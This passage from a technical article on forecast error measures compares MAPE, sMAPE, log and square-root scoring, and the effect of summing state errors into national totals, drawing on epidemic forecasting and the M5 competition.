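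Neither scale is right for every dataset. Another dataset has 21 weather variables, including temperature and humidity, and an average of raw errors in different units has no clear meaning. Deaths in 51 states are more like the electricity data, because the errors are all in the same units and their total matters to someone.

Small differences on the normalised scale can also be hard to interpret. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026), in *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, ask what has improved when a model lowers its MSE by 0.003. If a state's weekly deaths have a standard deviation of 100, lowering the normalised MSE from 0.161 to 0.158 reduces the RMSE from 40.1 to 39.7 deaths. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto suggest scaled errors such as MASE for comparing datasets, though an average MASE can't be converted back into deaths either.

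Flu forecasters use normalised data too. Jafari, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting*, compared models on the percentage of doctor visits for flu-like illness in ten US regions. They normalised each region with the median and interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the values) of its training data. They report MSE and a second score, NNSE:

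NNSE = 1 / (1 + r)

Here r is the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared differences between the observed values and their mean. A perfect forecast has r = 0 and scores 1, and always predicting the mean gives r = 1 and a score of 0.5.

For a single series and horizon, a lower MSE always means a higher NNSE, so both scores rank methods the same way. Averaged over the whole experiment, however, the TimeLLM model had a better MSE than Chronos-Bolt-base (0.724 against 0.730) but a worse NNSE (0.772 against 0.780). This reversal can only come from how the two scores weight the regions, horizons and repeated runs.

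A reader can recover errors in counts from normalised scores if a paper lists the scores by region along with each region's divisor. Suppose weekly deaths in two states have standard deviations of 200 and 5. Method A has normalised MAEs of 0.3 and 0.6, and method B has 0.4 in both states. Multiplying by the standard deviations gives MAEs of 60 and 3 deaths for A, and 80 and 2 for B. If the paper printed only the average scores, 0.45 for A and 0.40 for B, B would rank first, and readers couldn't tell that A's errors were smaller by a total of 19 deaths a week.

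## Percentage and logarithmic errors

Percentage errors can change which method ranks first within a single state because their divisor, unlike a constant, is small in quiet weeks and large at the peak. Taking logarithms has a similar effect.

Suppose a state has 10 deaths in a quiet week and 200 in a peak week. Method A forecasts 15 and 190, and method B forecasts 11 and 170.

| | Method A | Method B |
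|---|---|---|
| Absolute error, quiet week | 5 | 1 |
| Absolute error, peak week | 10 | 30 |
| Mean absolute error | 7.5 | 15.5 |
| Percentage error, quiet week | 50% | 10% |
| Percentage error, peak week | 5% | 15% |
| Mean percentage error | 27.5% | 12.5% |

Method A's MAE is about half of Method B's, but its mean percentage error is more than twice as large. Missing by one death is a 10% error in the quiet week and a 0.5% error in the peak week, so the same miss counts 20 times as much in the quiet week.

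### Three measures of relative error

With f for the forecasts and y for the observed values, the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) and the mean absolute log error over n weeks are:

MAPE = (100% / n) × Σ |f − y| / y

sMAPE = (100% / n) × Σ |f − y| / [(f + y) / 2]

mean absolute log error = (1 / n) × Σ |ln f − ln y|

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of their ratio, so the log error depends only on the ratio of the forecast to the observed value. The table shows four forecasts for a week with 100 observed deaths.

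| Forecast | Absolute error | Percentage error | Symmetric percentage error | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50% | 67% | 0.69 |
| 200 | 100 | 100% | 67% | 0.69 |
| 10 | 90 | 90% | 164% | 2.30 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 900% | 164% | 2.30 |

A forecast of half the true count and a forecast of double the true count have the same absolute log error, ln 2, or about 0.69. Raising e to the power of the absolute log error gives the factor by which the forecast is off, so 0.69 means a factor of 2, and 0.1 means a factor of 1.105, or about 10%.

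sMAPE is called "symmetric" because it gives the same score to a forecast of half the observed value as to a forecast of double. Forecasts that are too low and too high by the same number of deaths still get different scores. If 100 deaths are observed, forecasts of 50 and 150 are both off by 50, but their symmetric percentage errors are 67% and 40%, and their log errors are 0.69 and 0.41. The ordinary percentage error is 50% for both.

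Within one region and week, MAPE divides every method's absolute error by the same number, so it ranks the methods as absolute error does. The rankings can differ only when errors are averaged over several weeks or regions. Log error can change the ranking even within a single week. If 100 people die, a forecast of 45 has a smaller absolute error than a forecast of 160 (55 against 60) but a larger log error (0.80 against 0.47).

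### Why MAPE favours low forecasts

MAPE is popular because percentages are easy to understand. In the business survey where 36% of respondents used absolute error, 44% used percentage error. But *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods* pointed out in 1992 that MAPE penalises forecasts above the actual value more heavily than forecasts below it. The percentage error can be at most 100% when a forecast is too low, but it has no limit when a forecast is too high.

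The textbook chapter *Error measures* uses the roll of a die to show that MAPE can favor forecasts below the mean. The average roll is 3.5, but always forecasting 3.5 gives an expected MAPE of 71%, compared with 61% for 3 and 52% for 2. Much of the difference comes from rolls of 1, for which a forecast of 3.5 is off by 250% and a forecast of 2 by 100%.

A result by Gneiting explains why 2 is the best forecast. Dividing each error by the outcome y has the same effect as dividing each outcome's probability by y and then using ordinary absolute error, for which the median is best. For the die, the new weights are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6, which add up to 2.45. The outcomes 1 and 2 make up 1.5 of this total, which is more than half, so the median of the reweighted die is 2.

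The same rule gives the size of the bias for skewed counts. If the logarithm of next week's count is normally distributed with standard deviation s, the forecast with the lowest expected MAPE is the median times exp(−s²). With s = 0.5, this forecast is 22% below the median, while the mean is 13% above it.

A method can gain on its rivals under MAPE by forecasting lower. Tofallis (2015), in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, found that MAPE systematically selects methods whose predictions are too low, and recommended the logarithm of the ratio of forecast to actual instead. In simulations where the scatter grew with the size of the values, the log measure was far better at selecting the right model.

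Gneiting's simulated asset prices are an extreme case. The "pessimist", who forecast 0.05 every day, had an average percentage error about 18 times smaller than that of the "statistician", who knew the process that generated the prices. A forecaster who submitted one ten-billionth every day had an even smaller error, almost exactly 100%.

Some forecasters divide by the forecast instead of the observed value. This reverses the bias, since a higher forecast increases the divisor. In the earlier example of a state that will have 10, 20 or 100 deaths with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the best forecast under this measure is 20, twice the median.

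*Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, by Bosse and colleagues, gives a rule for avoiding such distortions: the rescaling must not depend on the forecast or on anything unknown when the forecaster submits it. MAPE breaks this rule because it divides by the outcome. An evaluator who wants relative errors could instead divide by the latest count available on the submission date. If that count was 100, a forecast of 150 and an outcome of 120 become growth factors of 1.5 and 1.2, an error of 0.3. With this divisor, the median is still the best forecast for absolute error.

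### Small counts and zeros

MAPE is undefined when the observed count is zero, and it can be very large when the count is small. If a method forecasts 4 deaths and 1 person dies, the error is 300%. In a state with 200 deaths, the forecast would have to be 600 too high to add as much to the average.

Some software leaves out weeks when the observed value is zero. *Error measures* criticizes this because it ignores the difference between forecasting 100 and forecasting 1,000 in those weeks. In a ranking over states, it would also drop much of the record of the smallest states.

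sMAPE can be computed for a week with zero deaths, but any positive forecast then scores 200%, whether it was 1 or 1,000. Kolassa (2026), in *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error*, adds that when zeros are common enough, the best forecast is zero every week. Take a state with 0 deaths with probability 0.6 and 5 with probability 0.4. Always forecasting 0 has an expected sMAPE of 80%, if a correct forecast of zero counts as no error. Every positive forecast scores at least 120%, because it gets 200% in 60% of weeks. Kolassa concludes that sMAPE is "either unnecessary or dangerous" and that forecasters should not use it.

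Negative counts can make some versions of sMAPE negative. *Errors on percentage errors* traces sMAPE to an "adjusted MAPE" that Armstrong proposed in 1985, with no absolute values in the divisor. Armstrong gave its range as 0 to 200, but it can be negative, and *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* reports negative sMAPEs on real data. In epidemic data, a correction can produce a negative weekly count. If a state reports −30 deaths and the forecast was 10, Armstrong's formula gives 40 / (−10), or −400%, so a large miss lowers the method's average error. Newer versions put absolute values in the divisor to prevent this.

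Other variants reduce the effect of small counts. One replaces each percentage error with its arctangent, which cannot exceed 1.57. But every positive forecast for a week with zero deaths then scores 1.57, so the size of the miss again makes no difference in those weeks. Another, the weighted MAPE described earlier, can be computed as long as at least one week has a death, but it ranks methods exactly as MAE does.

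### The case for logarithms

Bosse and colleagues recommend scoring the logarithms of forecasts and observations as well as the raw counts, and they give three reasons. They developed the argument for WIS, but most of it applies directly to the absolute error of a point forecast.

The log error approximates the relative error. When the ratio of forecast to actual value is close to 1, its natural logarithm is close to the ratio minus 1, so a forecast that is 10% too high has a log error of 0.095. For large misses, the log error no longer approximates the percentage error used in MAPE, but it stays close to the symmetric percentage error even when the forecast is two or three times too high or too low. For a forecast three times too high, the log error is 1.10 and the symmetric percentage error is 100%.

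The second reason comes from how epidemics grow. If a state has y₀ deaths now and deaths grow at an average rate r per week, it will have y₀ × exp(r × t) deaths after t weeks. A forecaster who expects a rate q predicts y₀ × exp(q × t). Taking logarithms and subtracting removes y₀:

log error = t × |q − r|

The log error is therefore the error in the growth rate times the elapsed time. Suppose a state has 100 deaths this week, the true growth rate is 0.3 per week, and two forecasters expect rates of 0.1 and 0.5.

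| Two weeks ahead | Deaths | Absolute error | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed, rate 0.3 | 182 | | |
| Forecast, rate 0.1 | 122 | 60 | 0.4 |
| Forecast, rate 0.5 | 272 | 90 | 0.4 |

Both forecasters misjudged growth by the same amount, but on raw counts the one who overestimated growth has a 50% larger error. An evaluator judging how well forecasters understand the epidemic's spread should prefer the log error, but a hospital that must staff beds for actual patients may prefer the error on raw counts.

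Persistence predicts no growth, so its log error is the size of the actual growth rate times the elapsed time. This error is the same whether deaths double from 20 to 40 or from 2,000 to 4,000. Long horizons still count for more in an average because the error grows with elapsed time. If the error in the growth rate is the same at every horizon, the four-week forecast contributes 40% of the total log error over horizons of one to four weeks.

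The third reason is that logarithms even out scores between large and small places when the variance of the counts grows with the square of their mean. Near a mean of m, a change of one death changes the logarithm by about 1/m, so:

standard deviation of ln Y ≈ (standard deviation of Y) / m

If the standard deviation of the outcome is always 30% of its mean, the standard deviation of its logarithm is about 0.3 in both California and Wyoming. A perfect forecaster would have about the same expected log error in both states.

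### Square roots for counts that vary less

If deaths are Poisson counts, whose variance equals the mean, log errors give small states too much weight. The typical errors from earlier, 10 deaths in a state with 100 expected deaths and 100 deaths in a state with 10,000, are about 0.095 and 0.010 on the log scale.

Taking square roots makes these about equal. Near a mean of m, one more death raises the square root by about 1 / (2√m), and the count's standard deviation is √m, so the square root's standard deviation is about 0.5 whatever the mean. In the two states, √110 − √100 is 0.49 and √10,100 − √10,000 is 0.50.

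Real counts usually fall between these cases. The table uses the earlier formula from Bosse and colleagues, variance = mean + mean² / 10, with the two approximations above.

| Expected count | Standard deviation, counts | Standard deviation, square roots | Standard deviation, logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 318 | 5.0 | 0.32 |
| Large place relative to small | 71 times | 7 times | 0.7 times |

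Taking logarithms comes closest to giving each place equal influence here, though the small place gets slightly more. Bosse and colleagues found much the same in the European COVID-19 forecasts, where errors grew almost in proportion to size. Expected scores for forecasts of 10 and 100,000 cases differed by a factor of about 2 after a log transformation and more than 10 after a square-root transformation.

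### The added constant

The logarithm of zero is undefined, so evaluators usually add a small constant a to every forecast and observation and score ln(x + a). Bosse and colleagues used a = 1. *Evaluation of the 2022 West Nile virus forecasting challenge, USA* also added one to its case counts before taking logarithms.

The constant affects the ranking. Suppose a small place has 2 deaths and a large one has 1,000. Method A forecasts 6 and 1,100, and method B forecasts 3 and 1,500.

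| Constant | Mean absolute log error, method A | Mean absolute log error, method B | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.41 | B |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.35 | B |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.24 | A |

Method B is better in the small place and method A in the large one. Adding 10 changes A's miss in the small place from 6 against 2 to 16 against 12, which reduces the ratio from 3 to about 1.3, but it barely changes the ratios in the large place.

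As a rule of thumb, Bosse and colleagues say the constant a has little effect on counts above 5a and almost none above 50a. With a = 1, the score is a reasonable measure of relative error for a state with 20 deaths, but not for a county with two cases of West Nile virus.

Adding a tiny constant a before taking logarithms stays close to the true logarithm, but it makes small misses produce very large errors when the true count is zero. If no one dies and the forecast is 1, the log error is 0.69 with a = 1 but 6.9 with a = 0.001, about the same as for a forecast a thousand times too high in a place with many deaths. When Bosse and colleagues set a to 0.001, the smallest countries received the most weight. When they set it to ten times the median count, the weights resembled those from scoring raw counts. They recommend plotting each place's average score for several constants before choosing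 one.

Converting counts to rates changes log errors only if the evaluator adds a constant. Without one, dividing the forecast and the observation by the same population leaves their ratio unchanged. But adding 1 to a rate per 100,000 people is equivalent to adding 395 deaths to California's count and about 6 to Wyoming's.

Reporting problems affect absolute and log errors differently. In the earlier backlog example, the accurate forecast of 100 has an absolute error of 300 in the week with 400 reported deaths, but a log error of 1.4. If the state reports nothing in a holiday week, the absolute error is 100, but the log error with a = 1 is 4.6. Evaluators who use logarithms therefore need to check for missing reports at least as carefully as for spikes.

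### Logarithms of counts and logarithms of scores

The evaluator must take logarithms of the forecasts and observations before computing the score. Taking the logarithm of a score computed on raw counts is a different operation, and it can reward forecasters for reporting something other than what they believe.

Bosse and colleagues showed that averaging the logarithms of scores can reward overconfident forecasts. They used outcomes whose logarithms had a standard deviation of 1 and scored forecast distributions with the continuous ranked probability score, which WIS approximates. When they scored raw or logged counts, the forecaster did best by reporting the true standard deviation. When they averaged the logarithms of the scores instead, the forecaster did best by reporting 0.9. This happens because the logarithm of a score falls without limit as the score approaches zero, so a few near-perfect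 forecasts can outweigh large misses.

The label "log scale" can refer to more than one operation. *Evaluating the roles of weather and bird dynamics* (2026), a study of West Nile virus forecasts, reports the logarithm of the ratio of a model's WIS to the baseline's, so a negative value means that the model did better than the baseline. Taking the logarithm of one overall ratio leaves the order of the models unchanged, but it does not turn errors in counts into relative errors. If the WIS came from raw counts, the largest places still dominate it.

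### The forecast that each scale favours

On raw counts, the mean is the best forecast for squared error and the median is the best for absolute error. On logarithms, squared error is lowest when the logarithm of the forecast equals the mean of the logarithms. Converted back to deaths, this is the geometric mean. For the state with 10, 20 or 100 deaths, it is:

10^0.6 × 20^0.3 × 100^0.1 = 15.5

The table gives the expected scores of three forecasts for that state.

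| Measure | Forecast 10 | Forecast 15.5 | Forecast 22 | Best forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE on counts | 29.0 | 27.2 | 26.4 | 22, the mean |
| RMSE on logarithms | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 15.5, the geometric mean |
| MAE on counts | 12.0 | 13.1 | 15.6 | 10, the median |
| MAE on logarithms | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 10, the median |

Squared error on square roots falls in between, with a best forecast of 18.0. Squared percentage error is lowest on average for a forecast of 11.2, about half the mean. The Rossmann Store Sales competition used this measure, according to *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*.

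The median is still the best forecast for absolute error after taking logarithms, because logarithms keep the outcomes in the same order. Gneiting gives the same result for any increasing transformation. Teams that submit medians, as in the forecast hubs, therefore don't need to change their forecasts when the evaluator moves from MAE on counts to MAE on logarithms. Their ranking can still change, because no team knows the true median and the two scales weight errors differently.

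RMSE on logarithms is also fairer than RMSE on counts to teams that submit medians. If a forecaster's uncertainty is symmetric on the log scale, such as "probably within a factor of two either way", the median equals the geometric mean. In the example they differ because the chance of 100 deaths skews the distribution even after taking logarithms.

Like the median, the geometric mean is too low for planning totals. Over 100 such weeks, forecasts of 15.5 add up to 1,550 deaths instead of the expected 2,200.

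### Correlation of logarithms

Taking logarithms also changes the correlation between forecasts and observed values, because it reduces the influence of large waves. Suppose a state has 10, 20, 40 and 800 deaths in four weeks, and a method forecasts 40, 20, 10 and 800. The method reverses the order of the first three weeks, but its correlation on counts is 0.998 because the last week is so much larger than the others. On logarithms the correlation is 0.83.

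Taking logarithms also changes which errors correlation ignores. Doubling every forecast still leaves the correlation unchanged, because it adds the same amount to every logarithm, but adding 100 deaths to every forecast usually changes it.

Taking logarithms doesn't solve the problem of pooling regions of different size. In the earlier example, where a method got the direction wrong in both a large and a small state, the pooled correlation is 0.97 on counts and 0.99 on logarithms. It stays high because the tenfold difference between the states is still far larger than the changes within them.

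## How adding states into a national total changes which errors matter

When an evaluator scores each state separately, a miss in Ohio doesn't affect the score for Texas. But if the national forecast is the sum of the state forecasts, the national error is the sum of the signed state errors, so misses in opposite directions offset each other and misses in the same direction add up.

Suppose method A predicts 10 deaths too many in one state and 10 too few in another, while method B predicts 6 too many in both. B has the lower MAE, 6 against 10. But when the two states are added together, A's errors cancel and its total is exactly right, while B's total is 12 too high.

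### Shared errors and separate errors

How much cancels depends on how often states miss in the same direction. Take N states of equal size whose errors average zero and have a standard deviation of σ, with a correlation of ρ between the errors of any two states. Squaring the sum of the errors gives N squared errors, which average σ² each, and N(N − 1) cross products, which average ρσ² each. Adding them up:

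variance of the national error = Nσ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If the forecast errors in each of 50 states average zero and have a standard deviation of 10 deaths, the RMSE in every state is 10, regardless of how the errors are correlated across states. But the RMSE of the national total increases about sevenfold, from 71 deaths if the errors are independent to 500 if they are perfectly correlated.

| Correlation between states' errors | RMSE in each state | National RMSE |
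|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 71 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 131 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 232 |
| 1 | 10 | 500 |

Even a small correlation has a large effect because 50 states have only 50 squared errors but 2,450 cross products.

Each state's error has a part that all states share, such as a misjudged national wave, and a part of its own, such as a local outbreak. In the row with a correlation of 0.2, the shared part has a variance of 20 and the separate part a variance of 80. The table shows the effect of halving one of these parts.

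| | Mean squared error in each state | National mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Original forecasts | 100 | 54,000 |
| Half the shared variance | 90 | 29,000 |
| Half the separate variance | 60 | 52,000 |

Halving the part of the error that states share improves the state forecasts by 10% and the national forecast by 46%. Halving the part that is separate for each state improves the state forecasts by 40% and the national forecast by 4%. State rankings therefore depend mostly on how well methods handle local variation, while national rankings depend mostly on errors shared across states.

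In practice, state forecasts can have largely the same errors, in the same direction. In the 2024–25 flu scores tabulated earlier, CMU-TimeSeries had an MAE of 154.6 admissions across 52 regions, which adds up to 8,039. Its national MAE was 7,885, or 98% of that sum. For Redman and Mullany's model, the figure was 80%. Independent errors proportional to population would have given about 20%. These ratios are only a rough guide, because a team's national forecast need not equal the sum of its state forecasts.

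California's contribution to the national error also depends on how correlated the states' errors are. If the errors are independent and proportional to population, the variance of the national error is the sum of the states' variances, and California contributes about 30% of it. If every state's forecast is off by the same percentage in the same direction, California contributes 11.5% of the national error, which is its share of the population.

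### Better in every state but worse for the nation

A method can have a lower error than another in all 50 states and still have a higher error in the national total. This happens to method B if its errors have a standard deviation of 8 in each state and a correlation of 0.1 between states, while method A's errors have a standard deviation of 10 in each state and are independent.

| | Method A | Method B |
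|---|---|---|
| RMSE in each state | 10 | 8 |
| RMSE for a total of 4 states | 20 | 18.2 |
| RMSE for a total of 50 states | 70.7 | 137.4 |

B is 20% better in every state and 9% better for the four-state total, but its error for the 50-state total is nearly twice A's. By the formula, A is better for the total when:

64 × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) > 100

This means (N − 1)ρ must exceed 0.5625. The correlation between B's errors in different states has to be above 0.19 with 4 states, but only above about 0.011 with 50. An evaluator looking at one pair of states would have trouble telling a correlation of 0.011 from zero.

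Biases with the same sign in every state also add up. If a method predicts b deaths too many on average in each of N states, it predicts Nb too many on average for the nation. Suppose B's errors are independent and still have a standard deviation of 8, but B predicts 3 deaths too many on average in each state. Its RMSE in each state is √(64 + 9) = 8.5, still below A's 10. Its national RMSE over 50 states is √(150² + 50 × 64) = 160, more than twice A's. B has a lower RMSE than A in every state as long as its bias is below 6 deaths, but a higher national RMSE once its bias is above 6/√N, which is 3 deaths with 4 states and 0.85 with 50.

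Ma and Fildes (2021), in *The performance of the global bottom-up approach in the M5 accuracy competition*, write the same relationship for items of any size. The expected squared error of a total is the sum of the items' squared errors plus the covariances between every pair of errors. They note that developers usually fit their models to the squared errors and ignore the covariances. A model can therefore get better at forecasting single items without getting better at forecasting their total.

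Adding states also pushes correlations between forecasts and observed values towards 1. Suppose each state's deaths are the sum of a wave shared by all states and independent random variation with the same variance as the wave. A method that forecasts the wave exactly, but none of the random variation, has a correlation of 0.71 in each state and 0.99 for the total of 50 states, where the random variation mostly cancels. A perfect method would have a correlation of 1 in both cases, so its advantage shrinks from 0.29 to 0.01.

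### Why the best forecasts by MAE do not add up

The state medians, which are the best forecasts for MAE, do not usually add up to the national median. Suppose a country has 50 independent states like the one in the earlier example, each of which could have 10, 20 or 100 deaths next week (with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1). Each state has a median of 10 and a mean of 22, so the medians add up to 500 but the expected national total is 1,100.

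No state can have fewer than 10 deaths, so 500 is also the lowest possible national total. The probability that all 50 states have their lowest count is about 1 in 120 billion. Any one state is unlikely to have 100 deaths, but on average five of the 50 will. The median national total is about 1,090, close to the mean, because the sum of many independent counts is much less skewed than any one of them.

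| | Sum of state medians | Sum of state means |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for each state | 10 | 22 |
| Expected absolute error in each state | 12 | 15.6 |
| Forecast for the nation | 500 | 1,100 |
| Expected absolute error for the nation | 600 | about 150 |

The forecaster who submits medians ranks first by MAE over the states but has four times the other forecaster's error for the nation. Both started from the same probabilities, so neither has made a mistake about the epidemic.

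The gap between the sum of the state medians and the median of the national total depends on how the states move together. If all 50 states always had the same count, the total would be 500, 1,000 or 5,000, and its median of 500 would equal the sum of the state medians. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* gives an example with two skewed series, each with a mean of 2 and a median of 1.678, so the medians add up to 3.36. The median of the total is 3.42 when the series have a correlation of 0.78, 3.67 when they are uncorrelated and 3.83 when the correlation is −0.66. The mean of the total is 4 in all three cases.

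The gap is wider under MAPE. Its best forecast for each of those series is 0.69, and these add up to 1.39, while its best forecast for the total is 2.67 when the series are uncorrelated. The paper concludes that squared error, or a weighted sum of squared errors, is the only common measure whose best forecasts always add up, because those forecasts are means. It recommends scoring forecasts that must add up with RMSE, and using MAE only if the forecasters' beliefs are symmetric. In forecast hubs that collect medians, a team whose state forecasts do not add up to its national forecast may therefore be reporting its beliefs correctly. An evaluator who adds up the state medians and scores the sum is judging the team on a number it did not intend as its national forecast.

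### Bottom-up, top-down and reconciled forecasts

Forecasts are called coherent if the parts add up to the total. Two simple methods ensure this. Bottom-up forecasting predicts each state and adds the results, while top-down forecasting predicts the nation and divides the result among the states, usually by their past shares. Bottom-up forecasting uses everything known about each state, but errors shared across states add up in the total. Top-down forecasting captures the national trend more clearly, but it misses changes in a state's share caused by an outbreak.

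In reconciliation, the forecaster predicts every state and the nation separately. The state forecasts usually don't add up to the national one, so the forecaster adjusts all of them until they do. Hyndman, Athanasopoulos, Wickramasuriya and colleagues developed the approach in a series of papers from 2009 to 2019. OTexts' *Further reading*, part of an online forecasting textbook, lists the papers in a suggested reading order. The most widely used version, MinT (short for minimum trace), comes from the 2019 paper and adjusts the least reliable forecasts the most.

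Suppose a team forecasts 100 deaths in one state and 50 in another, and a separate model forecasts 165 for the two combined. Past errors of the three forecasts were uncorrelated and had standard deviations of 10, 5 and 5. The state forecasts add up to 150, which is 15 below the forecast total. MinT divides this gap in proportion to the error variances, which are 100, 25 and 25, so the first state's forecast rises by 10, the second's rises by 2.5 and the total falls by 2.5.

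| | First state | Second state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate forecast | 100 | 50 | 165 |
| Standard deviation of its error | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Reconciled forecast | 110 | 52.5 | 162.5 |
| Standard deviation of its error | 5.8 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

The reconciled total is a weighted average of two forecasts of the same number, 165 from the national model and 150 from adding up the states, with more weight on the one that has been more accurate. The review *Forecasting* (2020) gives this as a main reason why reconciliation tends to improve accuracy, since averaging several forecasts usually does. For any number of states, the calculation is:

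reconciled forecasts = S(S′W⁻¹S)⁻¹S′W⁻¹ŷ

Here ŷ is the list of separate forecasts, S is a matrix of zeros and ones that turns the state values into a list of all the values, including the total, and W holds the variances and covariances of the separate forecasts' errors.

Reconciliation guarantees only coherence, because the final multiplication by S makes the results add up whatever the inputs were. *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* (2026) sets out two assumptions on which the gain in accuracy depends. The separate forecasts must be unbiased, and the forecaster must know W, which in practice is estimated from past errors. With 51 states and a nation, W has 1,378 distinct entries, too many to estimate reliably from a few seasons of weekly data.

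If the national model in the example is biased and the true counts are 100 and 50, reconciliation reduces the national miss from 15 to 12.5 but makes two perfect state forecasts miss by 10 and 2.5. Reconciliation also does nothing for forecasts that already add up. *Hierarchical forecasting* (2026) shows that MinT adjusts forecasts only when the state forecasts don't sum to the national one, so if all of them are 20% too high, they stay 20% too high. MinT is a poor fit for medians because it minimises squared error and medians need not add up.

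*Model Selection in Reconciling Hierarchical Time Series* reports that MinT has strong theoretical and empirical support but that other methods sometimes beat it. The paper therefore proposes choosing the reconciliation method to suit the data.

### The M5 competition at twelve levels

The M5 competition shows how much the level of aggregation matters. Thousands of teams forecast 28 days of sales of 3,049 Walmart products in ten stores in California, Texas and Wisconsin. According to *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020), each team submitted forecasts for 30,490 product-store combinations, and the organisers summed these to get forecasts at eleven higher levels, the highest being total sales. At each level they averaged the RMSSE over the series, weighted by revenue, and a team's final score was the plain average of its 12 level scores.

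The table shows five of the top 50 teams and the organisers' best benchmark, which forecast each product in each store with exponential smoothing (a weighted average that favours recent days) and added up the results. Lower scores are better.

| | Total sales | Ten stores | Store departments | Products by store | Average of all 12 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YJ_STU, ranked 1st | 0.199 | 0.400 | 0.573 | 0.884 | 0.520 |
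| Matthias, 2nd | 0.186 | 0.416 | 0.594 | 0.907 | 0.528 |
| mf, 3rd | 0.236 | 0.421 | 0.600 | 0.875 | 0.536 |
| wyzJack_STU, 6th | 0.248 | 0.431 | 0.584 | 0.875 | 0.544 |
| Daniela A, 28th | 0.162 | 0.483 | 0.679 | 0.892 | 0.561 |
| Exponential smoothing, bottom-up | 0.426 | 0.580 | 0.728 | 0.915 | 0.671 |

The winner's error was 53% below the benchmark's for total sales but only 3% below it for single products in single stores. On average, the top 50 teams beat the benchmark by 40% for total sales and by 3% at the three product levels.

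Rankings also changed with the level of aggregation. Daniela A had the best forecast of total sales but finished 28th overall. Matthias ranked first of the 50 at four of the upper levels but 48th or 49th at the three product levels, where its average score equaled the benchmark's. The overall winner ranked first at four levels and between 11th and 13th at the product levels.

The final ranking depended mostly on the upper levels, one to nine, which contain only 154 of the 42,840 series but carry three-quarters of the weight. Teams' scores also differed more at these levels. Among the top 50, scores for total sales ranged from 0.162 to 0.359, while scores for products by store ranged from 0.875 to 0.912. The organisers weighted the levels equally because the contest did not represent any particular business decision. If the three product levels had carried half the weight instead of a quarter,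 the winner would have stayed first, but Matthias would have dropped from second to about ninth.

Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, found that the winner had a lower squared error than the benchmark on 58.5% of the series, and Matthias on only 6.7%. Kolassa attributes the second figure to Matthias submitting only whole numbers. A forecast of 0 or 1 is crude for a product that sells 0.4 units a day, but these rounding errors are small compared with the total sales of a department or store.

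Two of the benchmarks show how shared errors cause such reversals. Croston's method, a standard tool for products that sell only on some days, forecasts the same average sales for every day. The seasonal naive method repeats the sales from the same weekday a week earlier. Croston's method was better for products by store, with a score of 0.926 against 1.176, but the seasonal naive method was better for total sales, with 0.560 against 0.900. The formula for the variance of a total suggests why. Repeating last week's sales copies random variation in each product, which mostly cancels in the total. A flat forecast avoids that noise but misses the weekly shopping pattern, which affects nearly all products on the same days, so the errors add up in the total.

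Whether bottom-up or top-down forecasting was more accurate depended on the model. With exponential smoothing, adding up 30,490 forecasts predicted total sales better than forecasting the total directly, with an error of 0.426 against 0.470. With ARIMA, forecasting the total directly was better, with an error of 0.615 against 0.829.

Ma and Fildes tested whether results like these hold in other periods. They built two versions of the bottom-up method that most top teams used. Both versions train a machine-learning model called LightGBM on all products together. The recursive version forecasts one day at a time, using each forecast as an input for the next, while the direct version forecasts all 28 days from known data. They scored both over five consecutive four-week periods.

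| Period | Total sales, recursive | Total sales, direct | Products by store, recursive | Products by store, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.561 | 0.817 | 0.827 |
| 2 | 0.558 | 0.550 | 0.824 | 0.852 |
| 3 | 0.589 | 0.238 | 0.845 | 0.867 |
| 4 | 0.213 | 0.565 | 0.814 | 0.835 |
| 5, the M5 test period | 0.537 | 0.188 | 0.867 | 0.872 |

For products by store, the recursive version was more accurate every time. For total sales, the more accurate version changed three times, and in the last three periods the worse version's error was more than twice the better one's. Ma and Fildes attribute this mainly to changes in the correlation between products' errors. At the upper levels, the recursive version's errors were least correlated in period 4, when it did best, and most correlated in period 5.

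They also tested reconciliation, with mixed results. When they forecast all 42,840 series separately with a simple regression and reconciled them, the average score over the 12 levels was worse in all five periods than when they added up the same regression's product forecasts. A second attempt started from better forecasts, using a LightGBM model of the 70 store departments for the upper levels and the recursive version for the product levels. The reconciled forecasts kept nearly all of the accuracy of each, and their average score was better than the department model's in every period, by up to 2%.

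### Flu admissions for the nation and the states

Djorno, Santillana and Yang forecast flu hospital admissions one week ahead over 80 weeks, for the nation, the 50 states and Washington, D.C. They compared an ARIMA model that used no search data to the same model with Google search data added at several stages of cleaning. The table gives each version's mean squared error divided by that of the model without search data.

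| Search data | Nation | States |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Raw | 1.54 | 1.22 |
| Similar searches grouped | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Grouped and smoothed | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Grouped, smoothed and long-term trends removed | 0.42 | 0.76 |

The five versions rank in the same order in both columns, but the differences between them are much larger for the nation. The 58% and 24% improvements mentioned earlier come from the last row and are reductions in mean squared error. The equivalent reductions in RMSE are 35% for the nation and 13% for the states.

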